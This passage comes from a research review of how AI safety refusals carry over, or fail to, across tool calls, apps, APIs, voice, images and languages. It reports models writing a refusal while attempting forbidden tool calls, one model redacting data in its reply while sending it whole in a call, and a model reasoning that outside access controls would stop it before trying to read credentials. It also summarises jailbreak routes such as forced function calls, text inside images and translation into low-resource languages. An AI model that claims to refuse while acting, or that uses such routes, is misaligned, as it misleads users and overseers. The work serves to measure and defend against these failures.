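| Copilot content exclusion | Inline suggestions, ordinary chat and code review; the Copilot app and CLI since September | Edit and agent modes in editors (last documented in August); the cloud agent (last documented in June); symbolic links and remote filesystems | GitHub, 23 June to 2 September 2026 |
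| Claude Code rule against reading a file | Most built-in file tools, recognised file commands and shell redirections | Scripts that open the file, commands that read it without naming it, and notebook editing | Anthropic, 25 November 2026 |
| Claude Code sandbox | Shell commands and the programs they start | Built-in file tools and other tools outside the shell | Anthropic, 25 November 2026 |
| Copilot local sandbox | Tools and commands in the CLI, the app and VS Code sessions on Agent Host | Cloud sessions and remote machines (documented for the September preview) | GitHub, 7 October 2026 |
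| VS Code's new priority for the enterprise MCP allowlist | Servers that VS Code starts | Servers that Agent Host manages | Releasebot, 4 November 2026 |

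## Experiments that pose the same request in chat and as a tool call

Researchers give a model the same harmful request in conversation and with tools that could carry it out, then compare what it does. They have to find out by experiment where a learned refusal applies, because training produces no list of the formats in which a model will refuse. For a fixed rule, a manual can list the tools covered.

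The first results date from 2024. In *The Dark Side of Function Calling*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) forced models to call a function prepared in advance, which according to Cartagena and Teixeira got past the models' chat refusals more than 90% of the time. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that Kumar and colleagues found GPT-4o complied with 12% of harmful requests in chat but 74% when connected to a web browser. Andriushchenko and colleagues built AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents, and found that leading models often complied even without a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat a refusal).

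### Refusals that come with a forbidden call

Cartagena and Teixeira built the GAP benchmark to count the runs in which a model both refuses a request and completes the harmful action, because the separate rates of refusal and harmful action can't show how often this happens. If a model refuses in half of its runs and completes a harmful action in half, it may refuse some requests and carry out the others, or it may do both in the same runs.

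The study tested six models in February 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in six regulated fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computing infrastructure. Each field had four or five simulated tools, seven scenarios in which the user wants something forbidden, and two in which the request is legitimate. In some of the seven, the user tries a trick, such as a false claim of authority or an invented emergency, and in one the user simply asks. With different system prompts, wordings and repetitions, there were 17,420 usable runs.

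A program scored the tool calls by applying fixed tests to each one, so no model's opinion entered into it. A run is *tool-call safe* if the model attempts no forbidden call. It is *text safe* if the model's final message contains a refusal and none of the personal data that the researchers planted in the tools. For a run x, the measure is

GAP(x) = 1 if x is text safe but not tool-call safe, and 0 otherwise.

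The 219 contradictions make up about 5% of the roughly 4,500 runs that combined a forbidden request with the cautious system prompt. That prompt told models to check that an action was authorised and to explain a refusal instead of calling tools.

That percentage understates the problem for anyone who relies on refusals, because it is calculated over all runs, including many with no refusal. Under the cautious prompt, the share of runs with a refusal in which the model also attempted a forbidden call ranged from 1% for Claude to 31% for DeepSeek V3.2. When the system prompt urged models to use their tools, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs and attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them, or 79%. A GAP rate of zero isn't reassuring either, since a model that never refuses will score zero even if it makes forbidden calls.

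The program identified refusals by their wording. To check it, Cartagena and Teixeira had GPT-5.2 label a sample, and the two agreed 97.1% of the time. In nearly all the disagreements, the program had missed a refusal, so it probably undercounted contradictions slightly. Using GPT-5.2 for this check is not ideal because it was also one of the models tested, but the likely undercount makes this less worrying.

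Depending on the system prompt, the share of runs without a forbidden call ranged from 74% to 95% for Claude and from 16% to 73% for GPT-5.2. Claude's high scores mostly reflect how rarely it used tools. With the neutral prompt, it made no tool call in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one call, only 11% to 24% were free of forbidden calls, depending on the model, with Claude highest. These shares are low partly because, in most of the fields, the test counts any call to a tool that holds sensitive data as forbidden. Because the headline rates include runs with no tool calls, they can't show which model chooses its calls more carefully. DeepSeek became safer when urged to use its tools, apparently because it then used them less, for reasons nobody has explained.

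A more serious objection, raised earlier, is that some refusals may have come after the forbidden calls. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, provide evidence that this is not the whole explanation. They gave seven small open models a tool that fetches a web page and 296 harmful requests. The models wrote a refusal in the same turn as 33.6% of the resulting calls, before they had seen the page. The rate ranged from zero in Mistral 7B, which made only 23 calls, to 47% in Mistral Nemo.

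Some of the models' written reasoning suggests how this can happen. In 222 of Claude's 254 unsafe runs, according to a rough keyword count by Cartagena and Teixeira, the model recognised the risk or the manipulation in its reasoning and made the call anyway. In one published case, it reasoned that the tools' own access controls could decide whether the user had permission, then tried to read four secret credentials. That run had such a control, which blocked the calls, but other runs had none. If a developer relies on the model to refuse, and the model assumes the developer has set up a permission check, an unsafe call may go through with neither safeguard in place.

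GPT-5.2 failed differently, sometimes redacting personal data in its message to the user while putting the full data in the tool call.

### One request in three versions

The GAP benchmark has no condition without tools, so it can't show whether the same model would have refused the same request in an ordinary chat. It compares refusals and tool calls from the same run, although *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) describes it as posing each request both in chat and as a tool call. That paper's experiment does include a chat condition.

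The researchers wrote 2,304 prompts in finance, healthcare, education and law, arranged in groups of three. Each group presents the same request as an ordinary chat message, as a message to a model with tools, and as a message to a model with tools that adds pressure to comply. The request is harmful in 384 groups and benign in the other 384. The researchers ran all the prompts on five open models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters.

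*Conditioned divergence* is the share of requests refused in chat for which the same model makes an unsafe call once it has tools:

conditioned divergence = (requests refused in chat but followed by an unsafe call with tools) / (requests refused in chat)

In chat, Qwen3-14B refused 289 of the 384 harmful requests (75.3%). With tools and no added pressure, it made an unsafe call on 150 of those 289, so its conditioned divergence is 51.9%. The measure excludes requests the model didn't refuse in chat, so a model can't score badly just because it rarely refuses.

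The calculation leaves out the 95 requests that Qwen did not refuse in chat. Qwen made an unsafe call on 209 of all 384 requests (54.4%). Of those calls, 150 were on requests it had refused in chat, so the other 59 were on the 95 it had not refused, a rate of 62%. The table gives the same calculation for each model, with the last column calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls on requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls on the other requests |
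|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |

All five models made fewer unsafe calls on requests they refused in chat, so refusals carry over to some extent. Llama's rate of unsafe calls was roughly half as high on those requests, but Qwen's was only about ten percentage points lower, which could be partly chance. The largest model was not the safest. The chat refusal rate is also a poor way to choose between models, because Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often in chat but Qwen's divergence was more than twice as high.

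Added pressure raised Qwen's divergence from 52% to 66% and Mistral's from 29% to 35%, but it left Llama's and Command R's unchanged and slightly lowered Gemma's. A cautious system prompt reduced divergence in every model compared with a neutral one, but the proportional reduction varied widely. Gemma's divergence fell from 25% to 3%, while Qwen's fell from 63% to 39%.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that rewording each request to suit its setting is an important weakness in this comparison. The chat version never mentions tools, while the other two name a particular tool. An instruction to use the patient record tool may look more like routine office work than a question about obtaining someone's records does. The measured difference therefore combines the effect of having tools with the effect of new wording.

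Two other results suggest that wording isn't the whole cause. Cartagena and Teixeira compared prompts that named a tool with prompts that stated only a goal, and found a significant difference in just one of six models, GPT-5.2. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that much of the change in refusal behaviour appears when a tool is available, before anyone tells the model to use it.

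### Keeping the wording the same

Yu, Carroll and Bentley avoided the wording problem in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) by using identical prompts with and without tools. They built a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a rule against splitting a larger payment to get around it. None of the prompts was a deliberate attack. Apart from the baseline, the prompts described the transfer ambiguously, required some arithmetic, claimed special authority or described an emergency.

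Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B each received 50 prompts of each kind in three settings: no tools, tools with a bank that let forbidden transfers through, and tools with a bank that blocked them. There were 1,500 runs in total. The table shows how often each model attempted or made a forbidden transfer with tools, and how often Mistral recommended something forbidden without them. Llama never recommended anything forbidden without tools.

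| Kind of prompt | Llama with tools | Mistral with tools | Mistral without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| Ambiguous description | 85% | 76% | 0% |
| Arithmetic needed | 82% | 57% | 18% |
| Claimed authority | 44% | 26% | 2% |
| Emergency | 12% | 18% | 18% |

In one example, the user asked for a transfer of $2,000 and called it an internal correction. Without tools, the model declined because the amount was over the limit. With tools and no blocking, it made two transfers of $1,000, which the second rule forbids.

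According to the study's abstract, both models complied perfectly without tools, but the results show that Mistral did not. In the emergency scenarios, it broke the rules equally often with and without tools. The two conditions are also not fully comparable, because a model without tools can break a rule only by giving bad advice, and declining a transfer has no consequence when the model could not have made it.

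Yu and colleagues also infer from the gap between attempted and completed transfers that blocking concealed about half of the unsafe behaviour, but their numbers don't support this very well. They report that in the arithmetic scenarios, Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of 100 runs and completed one in 41%. These 100 runs appear to combine 50 with blocking and 50 without. If Llama tried equally often in both, it would have completed about 41 transfers simply because the bank blocked them in half of the runs.

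The main finding for Llama is hard to dismiss, since its violation rate rose from zero to as high as 85% with the same prompts and rules. But the experiment covered only one task and two old models, so the rates are weak evidence of how current models behave.

### Judging an action and choosing it

A model may refuse a request in chat but carry it out with a tool, either because it doesn't recognise during the task that the action is unsafe or because it recognises this and goes ahead anyway. In *SameFact*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate judgment from action by holding everything else in the situation fixed.

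The researchers wrote 300 pairs of situations in which an agent is about to take a particular action, such as sending a dataset to an outside recipient. The two situations in a pair are identical except for one fact that makes the action safe or unsafe. For example, a transfer rule might include the recipient in one version and exclude it in the other. The researchers gave both versions to six models in three forms. In the *judgment* form, they asked the model whether to allow or block the action. In the *checkpoint* form, the model could either take the action or stop. In the *open* form, it continued with its task and could take the action, do something else or stop.

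A model that pays attention to the fact should respond differently to the two versions. The researchers call the size of this difference *sensitivity*:

sensitivity in judgment = P(block | unsafe) − P(block | safe)

sensitivity in action = P(take the action | safe) − P(take the action | unsafe)

GLM-4.7-Flash distinguished safe from unsafe actions much better when asked for a judgment than in the open form. When asked for a judgment, it blocked 0.6% of safe actions and 59.4% of unsafe ones, a sensitivity of 58.8 points. In the open form, it took 100% of the safe actions and 98.3% of the unsafe ones, a sensitivity of 1.7 points.

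| Model | Judgment | Checkpoint | Open action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 73.2 | 68.0 | 42.0 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 70.6 | 46.0 | 40.1 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 58.8 | 36.1 | 1.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54.8 | 27.9 | 19.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 53.9 | 45.0 | 37.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.8 | 40.9 | 10.8 |

All six models were less sensitive when acting than when judging, but the size of the drop varied a lot by model and by kind of fact. Qwen's sensitivity fell from 94.5 to 79.6 points when an explicit rule forbade the action, and from 94.7 to 40.0 when it had to infer that the action would have a harmful consequence. Three other models also remained fairly sensitive to explicit rules when acting, but DeepSeek and GLM largely ignored them, even though they blocked most of the same actions when judging.

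Part of the explanation is that the judgment form asks about safety and the open form doesn't. A follow-up experiment separately varied two features of the action forms. One was whether the prompt presented the choice as a checkpoint, with a notice that the answer was only a decision and no tool would run. The other was whether the model could choose an alternative action. The checkpoint presentation raised sensitivity in all six models, by between 8.4 and 29.3 points. Removing the alternatives raised it by 20.4 points in DeepSeek but lowered it by 6.3 in Gemma. No single correction factor can therefore convert scores from one form to another.

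The follow-up told the models in every version that they were working in an inert mock sandbox, so some may have treated the unsafe action as harmless. Some of the test pairs may also have been flawed. Two reviewers checked 120 pairs, and both approved 105 of them on every criterion. Their most common doubt was whether the supposedly unsafe version really described a violation. Flawed pairs could explain why models failed to block some actions, but not why sensitivity fell between forms, since all three forms used the same pairs.

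Chen and colleagues' results give some support to having a separate model review each action before it runs, as the guard classifier in Claude Code's auto mode does. GLM took nearly all of the unsafe actions when it was acting but blocked 59% of them when asked to judge them, so as a reviewer it would still have missed about four in ten.

### What changes inside the model

These experiments show that behaviour changes when tools are available, but not why. Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that a model chooses its words and its tool calls through partly separate internal processes, and that refusal training mainly affects the process that chooses words. This would be a case of mismatched generalisation. Gupta and colleagues examined the internals of their five models to test a similar idea.

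As a model processes a request, each of its layers represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. The researchers recorded these numbers at the point where the model was about to answer, for harmful and for benign chat requests. They then subtracted the benign average from the harmful average. The result is a direction in the space of possible internal states:

refusal direction = mean(harmful requests) − mean(benign requests), scaled to length 1

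For any new request, they could measure how far the model's internal state lay along this direction. They call this number the *refusal activation*. Arditi and colleagues had earlier found that removing such a direction made chat models stop refusing.

In every model except Llama, the refusal activation was lower when tools were available than for the same request in chat. In all five models, lower activation was associated with unsafe calls. A randomly chosen run with an unsafe call had lower activation than a randomly chosen run without one 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the model (an AUC of 0.76 to 0.86), compared with 50% by chance. This makes the activation a useful warning sign but not a reliable filter.

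If the drop in activation caused the unsafe calls, restoring the activation should prevent them. The researchers took runs with tools and reset the activation to its value in the matching chat run. In Qwen, this prevented 24% of the unsafe calls, but the model made a safe call instead in only 9% of cases and made no call in the other 15%. The pattern was most extreme in Gemma, where the reset prevented 90% of unsafe calls, nearly always because the model made no call. When a model still made a call after the reset, that call was unsafe 80% to 96% of the time.

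The direction therefore seems to affect whether a model acts much more than which action it chooses. Pushing the activation higher had the same drawback. The strongest push that left Qwen's output intelligible cut its unsafe calls from 54% to 24% of harmful requests, but it also cut tool use on benign requests from 66% to 48%. In Mistral and Llama, a push strong enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls also removed close to 90% of benign calls.

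The measurements don't fully support the name "refusal direction". Removing the direction made Mistral, Command R and Llama refuse less in chat, as expected, but made Qwen and Gemma refuse more. Llama's figures should also be treated with caution, because its rate of unsafe calls was 29% in the main results but between 45% and 61% at the start of the intervention tests, with no clear explanation. A single direction may capture only part of how a model represents refusal, so the intervention's failure to prevent most unsafe calls doesn't prove that refusal has little to do with them.

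*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* finds that models with tools still hold substantial information about whether a request is harmful, but apply a different threshold for refusing. This fits GLM's behaviour in SameFact, where the model took many actions that it could identify as unsafe.

A small training experiment by Nawal and colleagues provides the strongest evidence against two fully separate processes. They trained their seven models on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 ordinary requests paired with helpful answers, with no tools in the training data. Harmful tool calls then fell by 20 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B, 55 in Hermes 3 and 62 in Mistral Nemo, and all three still used the tool on about 95% or more of benign requests. Training on text alone can therefore reduce harmful tool calls. The results were less clean in the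 other four models, which used the tool less on benign requests or produced broken output. The researchers trained each model only once.

### Whether a forbidden call in a test is harm

All of these experiments used simulated tools or stored data. The tools in the GAP benchmark return all their data without checking who requested it, whereas a real hospital or bank would normally require a login and might refuse the request. Cartagena and Teixeira therefore describe their results without enforcement as upper limits on what models would attempt.

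Gupta and colleagues recorded tool calls without running them, and some would probably have failed. In one published example, Gemma declined to fetch a patient's record without a proper access request and requested the patient's number. In the same turn, it called the record tool with an invented number to request protected health information. A real system might have returned an error or a stranger's record. In another example, Llama entered the field's name as the client's identity, which would almost certainly match no client. The scoring program counted both calls as unsafe.

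These rates therefore measure how often a model attempts a forbidden action, and the harm done depends on the tool. A payment does harm as soon as it goes through, but fetching a public web page may do none, and a model might have a good reason to read a page before refusing to help. Nawal and colleagues followed their runs to the final answer. After a model had fetched a page for a harmful request, GPT-4o judged the answer harmful 74.5% of the time on average across the seven models, or 59.5% of the time under a stricter standard for harm.

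The models' age limits what the results show about products in late 2026. The GAP benchmark covers closed models that were current in February. Nawal and colleagues also tested three older closed models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. These models fetched the page for 21% to 44% of harmful requests, compared with 93% to 99% of benign requests for a summary of the same page, so their safety training clearly had some effect on tool use. When they did fetch the page for a harmful request, GPT-4o judged 36.5% to 77.9% of their answers harmful, depending on the model. SameFact includes newer models, such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3, but none from OpenAI or Anthropic. The pattern persisted from 2024 to 2026, so it would be unwise to assume that it has disappeared, but finding the rate for a current flagship model would require a new test.

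Counting only tool calls can also mislead in the opposite direction, because a model may decline to use a tool and then supply the harmful content from memory. Mistral 7B fetched the page for 7.8% of harmful requests, the lowest rate of the seven models that Nawal and colleagues studied in full. But when it made no call, 64.5% of its answers were harmful. Overall, it gave harmful answers to 67% of the requests, a higher rate than that of four models that used the tool far more often.

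## Comparisons of one model through its app, its API, voice and images

AI companies usually offer a model both in an app for the public, such as ChatGPT, and through an API that other companies use to build their own products. Most researchers test the API, because software can easily send it thousands of requests. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites a review of 113 studies of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. In 96% of those studies, researchers mainly used APIs. The results apply to the public's experience only if the app and the API behave alike, and several comparisons from 2026 found that they often don't.

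### What an app adds to the model

When someone types a question into an app, the app puts the maker's system prompt in front of it and may add notes from the user's earlier conversations or tools such as web search. A router may also choose which model answers. In 2025, for example, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT might pass sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or to a model that reasons for longer. Filters may check the question, the answer or both.

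An API request contains only what the developer puts in it. The developer chooses the model, its memory and tools, and whether to include a system prompt. The model's maker may still filter these requests, though not necessarily with the filters it uses in the app. In most experiments, "the API" means the model with no system prompt. Few members of the public use the model this way, since a company that builds a chatbot on the API will normally add its own instructions.

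In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) divided the API and the chatbot interface into layers and asked which layers an outside researcher can control. The table condenses their list.

| Layer | In the maker's app | Through the API | What an outside tester can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Hidden, written by the maker | The developer's own, or none | Try copies that have circulated publicly |
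| Memory and personal settings | Taken from the user's account | Whatever the developer sends | Turn them off in the app |
| Routing | May depend on account, plan or trial group | The developer names a model | Hold the visible factors constant |
| Tools | May start automatically | Only those the developer adds | Turn most of them off |
| Randomness and reasoning effort | The maker's defaults | Partly adjustable | Vary them through the API |
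| Exact model version | Chosen by the maker | The closest documented version | Nothing |
| Hidden filtering of answers | Possible | Possible | Nothing |

### Protective answers by voice, by text and through the API

In July 2026, Lee, Lee and colleagues gave Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok the same account of an injury (*Not the Same Protector*, 2026). The speaker swears, mentions crying, and describes how an argument over a borrowed belonging turned into a fight. The account is about 120 words long and doesn't say how serious the injury is. The researchers typed it into each product's app, played recordings of it to the app's voice mode, and sent recordings through the API without a system prompt. They collected 30 responses from each product in each condition, 360 in all.

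Two of the behaviours they counted matter most here. A *medical directive* is a clear instruction to get medical care, and a *safety confirmation* is a question meant to find out whether the user is safe or hurt. The table gives the number of responses out of 30 that contained each.

| Product | Safety question: API | Voice | Text | Medical directive: API | Voice | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
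| Claude | 0 | 22 | 23 | 30 | 25 | 30 |
| Gemini | 0 | 8 | 28 | 30 | 25 | 30 |
| GPT | 0 | 15 | 4 | 30 | 21 | 30 |
| Grok | 0 | 4 | 0 | 30 | 10 | 30 |

None of the 120 API responses asked about the user's safety. All 120 told the user to get medical care, and some added advice about what to do if the other person was still nearby, but only a question counts as safety confirmation. Product instructions that encourage a model to keep a conversation going may explain part of the difference, but the experiment can't test this.

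The API and the apps also mostly ran different models. Gemini used 3.1 Flash-Lite in the API and 3.5 Flash in the app, and GPT and Grok differed in the same way. Only Claude used a model with the same name, Sonnet 5, in both, but Anthropic's API didn't accept audio, so the researchers sent a transcript with measurements of the speaker's pitch, pace and loudness. Eight of GPT's 30 API responses hit a length limit, and some of them might have ended with a question if they hadn't been cut off.

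The comparison between voice and text is cleaner because both took place in the makers' apps. All four products always recommended medical care by text but did so less often by voice. Chance could explain much of the drop from 30 to 25 for Claude and Gemini, but Grok's drop from 30 to 10 is too large for that. British clinical guidance advises anyone with concerns after a head injury to seek medical advice immediately, so an answer without that recommendation omits important advice.

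Lee and colleagues argue that shorter spoken answers can't fully explain the drop. GPT's median answer had 113 words by voice and 118 by text, yet nine of its voice answers lacked the directive. Those nine had a median of 26 words, however, compared with 140 for the voice answers that included it. Length may therefore still explain part of the drop, though something else may determine when an answer is short. The researchers collected GPT's app responses through Work, a ChatGPT interface for tasks, and ordinary chat may behave differently.

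The researchers counted behaviours without judging whether they were appropriate, so the results don't rank the products. They also used one story in one language. The table does show that a tester who tried only the text version of Grok would have recorded a perfect score for medical advice and missed the failures in the voice version.

### Twenty-turn conversations with ChatGPT

*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an audit by Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), comes closer to comparing a model with itself. It compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 in ChatGPT with the API versions that OpenAI provides so that outsiders can evaluate what ChatGPT does. OpenAI describes the GPT-5 API version as the one currently in the app.

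Another language model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who could slide into conspiracy theories or the early stages of mania. The researchers tested whether ChatGPT would encourage this or steer the user towards help. Each of 14 opening messages began a 20-turn conversation with each of the two ChatGPT models through both the app and the API, making 56 conversations. For the app, research assistants copied the messages across by hand. Two assistants graded every answer, rating the strength of each instance of a behaviour from 1 to 3. The table shows the average total strength per turn.

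| Behaviour | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, app | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refers the user to outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |
| Pushes back against the user | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Reinforces a delusion | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Praises or flatters the user | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

GPT-4o referred users to help about 40 times as often in the app as through the API. The exact ratio is unreliable because the API number is tiny, but the model regularly suggested help in the app and almost never did through the API. It also reinforced delusions nearly twice as strongly through the API. A study that used only the API would have made ChatGPT look considerably more dangerous than it was.

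GPT-5 showed the reverse for referrals, scoring 0.65 higher through the API than through the app. This difference is much less certain because the standard errors are 0.44 for the API and 0.27 for the app, so a gap of this size could easily arise by chance in 14 conversations per route. On delusions and flattery, GPT-5 scored about the same on both routes.

OpenAI's router could explain part of GPT-4o's better results in the app. If ChatGPT passed some of the more worrying conversations to GPT-5, the app's results partly reflect GPT-5's behavior. Kirgis and colleagues found no indication that the router also handles API requests to GPT-4o, and they couldn't see which model had written a given answer.

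In the app, GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred users to help about equally often overall, but at different points in the conversation. GPT-4o did so most around the fourth turn and then less and less. GPT-5 made most of its referrals near the end, when the simulated user had usually gone further into the delusion, so a short test would have favoured GPT-4o, the older model.

### Where the app is the less careful route

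Klem and Peters's results suggest that, for a different kind of behaviour, safeguards can be weaker in the app than in the API. They tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek with posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. In one test, they used 1,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault, and checked whether the model validated the writer, softened its criticism or accepted the writer's version of events. In all, they collected 57,000 responses.

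The apps were generally more sycophantic than the APIs. The largest difference had an odds ratio of 7.56, which would turn a rate of 20% through an API into about 65% in the app. One possible cause is that makers instruct their apps to be warm and supportive. Earlier research linked a warmer manner with more sycophancy.

DeepSeek was an exception on *moral sycophancy*, which means telling both sides of the same quarrel that they did nothing wrong. Klem and Peters gave the model 1,000 conflicts twice, once from each person's point of view. DeepSeek cleared both sides in 43% of cases in its app and 82.3% through its API, so a warmer system prompt in the app can't explain the difference.

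Wang and colleagues ran the same kind of test on seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and found a result similar to Klem and Peters's main finding. On average, the models cleared both sides in 33% of conflicts in the apps and 21% through the APIs. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate was 56% in the app and 27% through the API. Only GPT-5.3 Instant had a slightly lower rate in the app, and the difference could be due to chance.

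The sycophancy test was one of nine benchmarks in the study, most of which have little to do with safety. The nine also cover topics such as school mathematics, common sense, general knowledge and social bias. Wang and colleagues sent each question five times to both the apps and the APIs, within seconds of each other, using fresh browser sessions with memory turned off. The APIs scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average. Of the 63 combinations of model and benchmark, 40 showed a statistically significant advantage for the API and two for the app.

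The gap between the API and the app was much larger than a few points on some tests. On WinoGrande, a test of common sense, GPT-5.4 Thinking answered 94% of questions correctly through the API but only 75% in the app. The apps also answered less consistently when the researchers repeated a question. Something in the apps changes the answers to ordinary questions, and it may affect refusals as a side effect. This makes it harder to attribute every difference in protective behaviour to a deliberate safety policy.

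A model can give more hostile answers through its app than through its API. Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, had language models fill in psychological questionnaires in Russian. Seven models did so through both the app and the API, and their API answers showed less hostility and aggression. The researchers had expected the reverse because they assumed that apps have stronger safety restrictions.

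This is weak evidence about the apps. The app answers came from the accounts of 15 volunteers who had used their chosen models for more than six months, and these products have memory, so earlier conversations may have influenced the answers. The instructions also differed slightly. Through the API, the models were asked for the first answer that came to mind, while in the apps they were asked for an accurate answer matching their "state". The researchers charted the differences without giving exact figures.

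In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) put sensitive statements to Gemini and ChatGPT and found that moderation differed systematically between the web interfaces and the APIs. A bare API is not always permissive. Proof News' *The Multiple Faces of Claude AI* reports that Claude, reached through its API, refused to answer a question about a common climate myth.

### Looking for the component responsible

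If the system prompt causes a difference, adding that prompt to an API request should reproduce the app's behaviour. Wang and colleagues tried this with five of their seven systems, using publicly circulated versions of the makers' prompts. The API's answers became less consistent, and so more like the app's, but its accuracy hardly changed. The average absolute gap between app and API went from 6.5 to 6.4 percentage points.

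They also varied the randomness of the answers and the amount of reasoning. Randomness did not significantly affect accuracy in any of their tests. Changing the amount of reasoning affected the score in one case out of eight, GPT-5.4 on a sentence-completion test, and only by about two points. These settings therefore don't explain most of the drop in the apps' scores.

The copied prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, so the experiment doesn't fully rule out the system prompt as the cause. The other possible causes are layers that outsiders can't inspect. The app may run a slightly different version of the model, perhaps one compressed to save computing power, or route some requests elsewhere. It may also filter or edit answers. Makers could settle the question by letting auditors switch one layer on or off at a time, but ordinary API access doesn't allow that.

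The comparisons can show a coverage gap without showing its cause, and the fix depends on the cause. If the API lacks a system prompt that the app has, a developer can write one. If the app has a filter that the API lacks, the developer has to build or buy another. If the API serves a different model, these fixes may not restore the app's behaviour.

### Changes without notice

A difference between routes may also disappear or reverse within months. Kirgis and colleagues compared their GPT-5 API results from early October 2025 with mid-August results from Spiral-Bench, the benchmark on which they had based their audit. Both tests used the same 14 opening messages and the same AI grader. Harmful behaviours outweighed protective ones by about ten to one in August, but by October protective behaviours were ahead by roughly as much. GPT-4o's API results hardly changed.

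Users would have seen the same model name on both dates. OpenAI designed this API version to follow whatever ChatGPT currently runs, so the model behind the name could change. Even so, a published safety score for "GPT-5" would have been badly out of date after two months. Differences in how the two teams ran their tests might explain part of the change, though GPT-4o's stable results make that less likely.

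*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) found a similar change in a model's app but not in its API. The study scored how far models validated a pseudo-scientific claim, with higher scores for more validation. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 74.8 through the API and 71.7 on the web. In the next round, the API score was still about 75, but the web average had fallen to 5.5 because most web answers gave the claim no credit. Among other models, GPT-4.1 scored higher through its API in one round (34.7, against 12.6 on the web), while Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on the web in another (35.7, against 15.0 through the API).

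Repeated testing can catch such changes, but on an app it is slow and may break the terms of service. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built AI Watchman, which tracks refusals over time on more than 400 topics. To estimate what ChatGPT's users experience, they combined OpenAI's moderation service with its best available model at the time, GPT-4.1 in July 2025 and GPT-5 from August. This is a practical compromise, but it assumes that the combined API services behave like the app. Wang and colleagues' results give good reason to doubt that assumption, at least for small differences.

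### Requests as images, speech or another language

The form of a request can affect whether the model refuses it, even when the app and the model stay the same. Wei and colleagues' idea of mismatched generalisation would predict this if refusal training consists mostly of typed English.

Early research found large gaps in safety between typed text and images. *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) put the text of harmful requests into pictures and gave them to six open models that could read images. On average, the attack succeeded for 82.5% of the requests. Developers often build such models by adding an image-reading component to a language model that has already had its safety training, so the model may not refuse the same words when they appear in a picture. A filter that reads only typed text would miss them too. The models tested date from 2023, so the figure is weak evidence about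 current products.

Speech adds a complication because a recording contains more than words. Some voice modes turn speech into text, pass it to an ordinary language model and read the answer aloud, so a text filter can check the transcript. Others, including the one OpenAI documents for its API, use a single model that listens and speaks directly. That model can respond to tone of voice and background noise, which a transcript leaves out.

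In their review of research from 2026, Lee and colleagues describe Kang and colleagues' finding that audio can be harmful because of the combination of what someone says, who appears to be speaking and what other sounds are present, even if the words alone would pass a check. They also describe how Yu, Jin and colleagues obtained restricted answers far more often by exploiting how words are spoken than with the same kind of attack in text. They report that hesitations and differences between speakers also made voice assistants perform worse in ways that tests with clean text don't reveal.

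Developers sometimes publish separate results for each mode. In its 2024 system card for GPT-4o, a safety report, OpenAI reported that the model gave a safe answer to 95% of test requests by text and 93% by audio. OpenAI reasonably concluded that refusals carried over well. But it had made the audio test largely by converting typed requests into synthetic speech, so the test checked whether the model still refused the same words when it heard them, but not how tone or background sound affected its answers. The test also didn't cover the kind of failure that Lee and colleagues found, in which voice modes left out useful advice when speakers had asked for nothing forbidden.

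Yong, Menghini and Bach found in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) that GPT-4 complied with about 1% of harmful requests in English. When they translated the requests into four languages with little training data and counted a request as successful if it worked in any of them, the rate rose to 79%. The most effective single language reached about 53%. As in the earlier example of five routes, a user who tries every language gets more harmful requests answered than one who uses only the least protected language.

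*There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, a more recent paper by Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, adds the user's location to the comparison. The researchers wrote unsafe statements about politics, religion, sexuality and other subjects from 12 countries and translated them into 12 languages. They then queried 15 models from 13 places, and ran some models on their own computers. Moderation varied with both language and location, especially on political subjects. Makers have to follow local laws, so some differences between countries may be deliberate rather than coverage gaps, but differences between languages in the same country are harder to justify.

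### Options that only developers have

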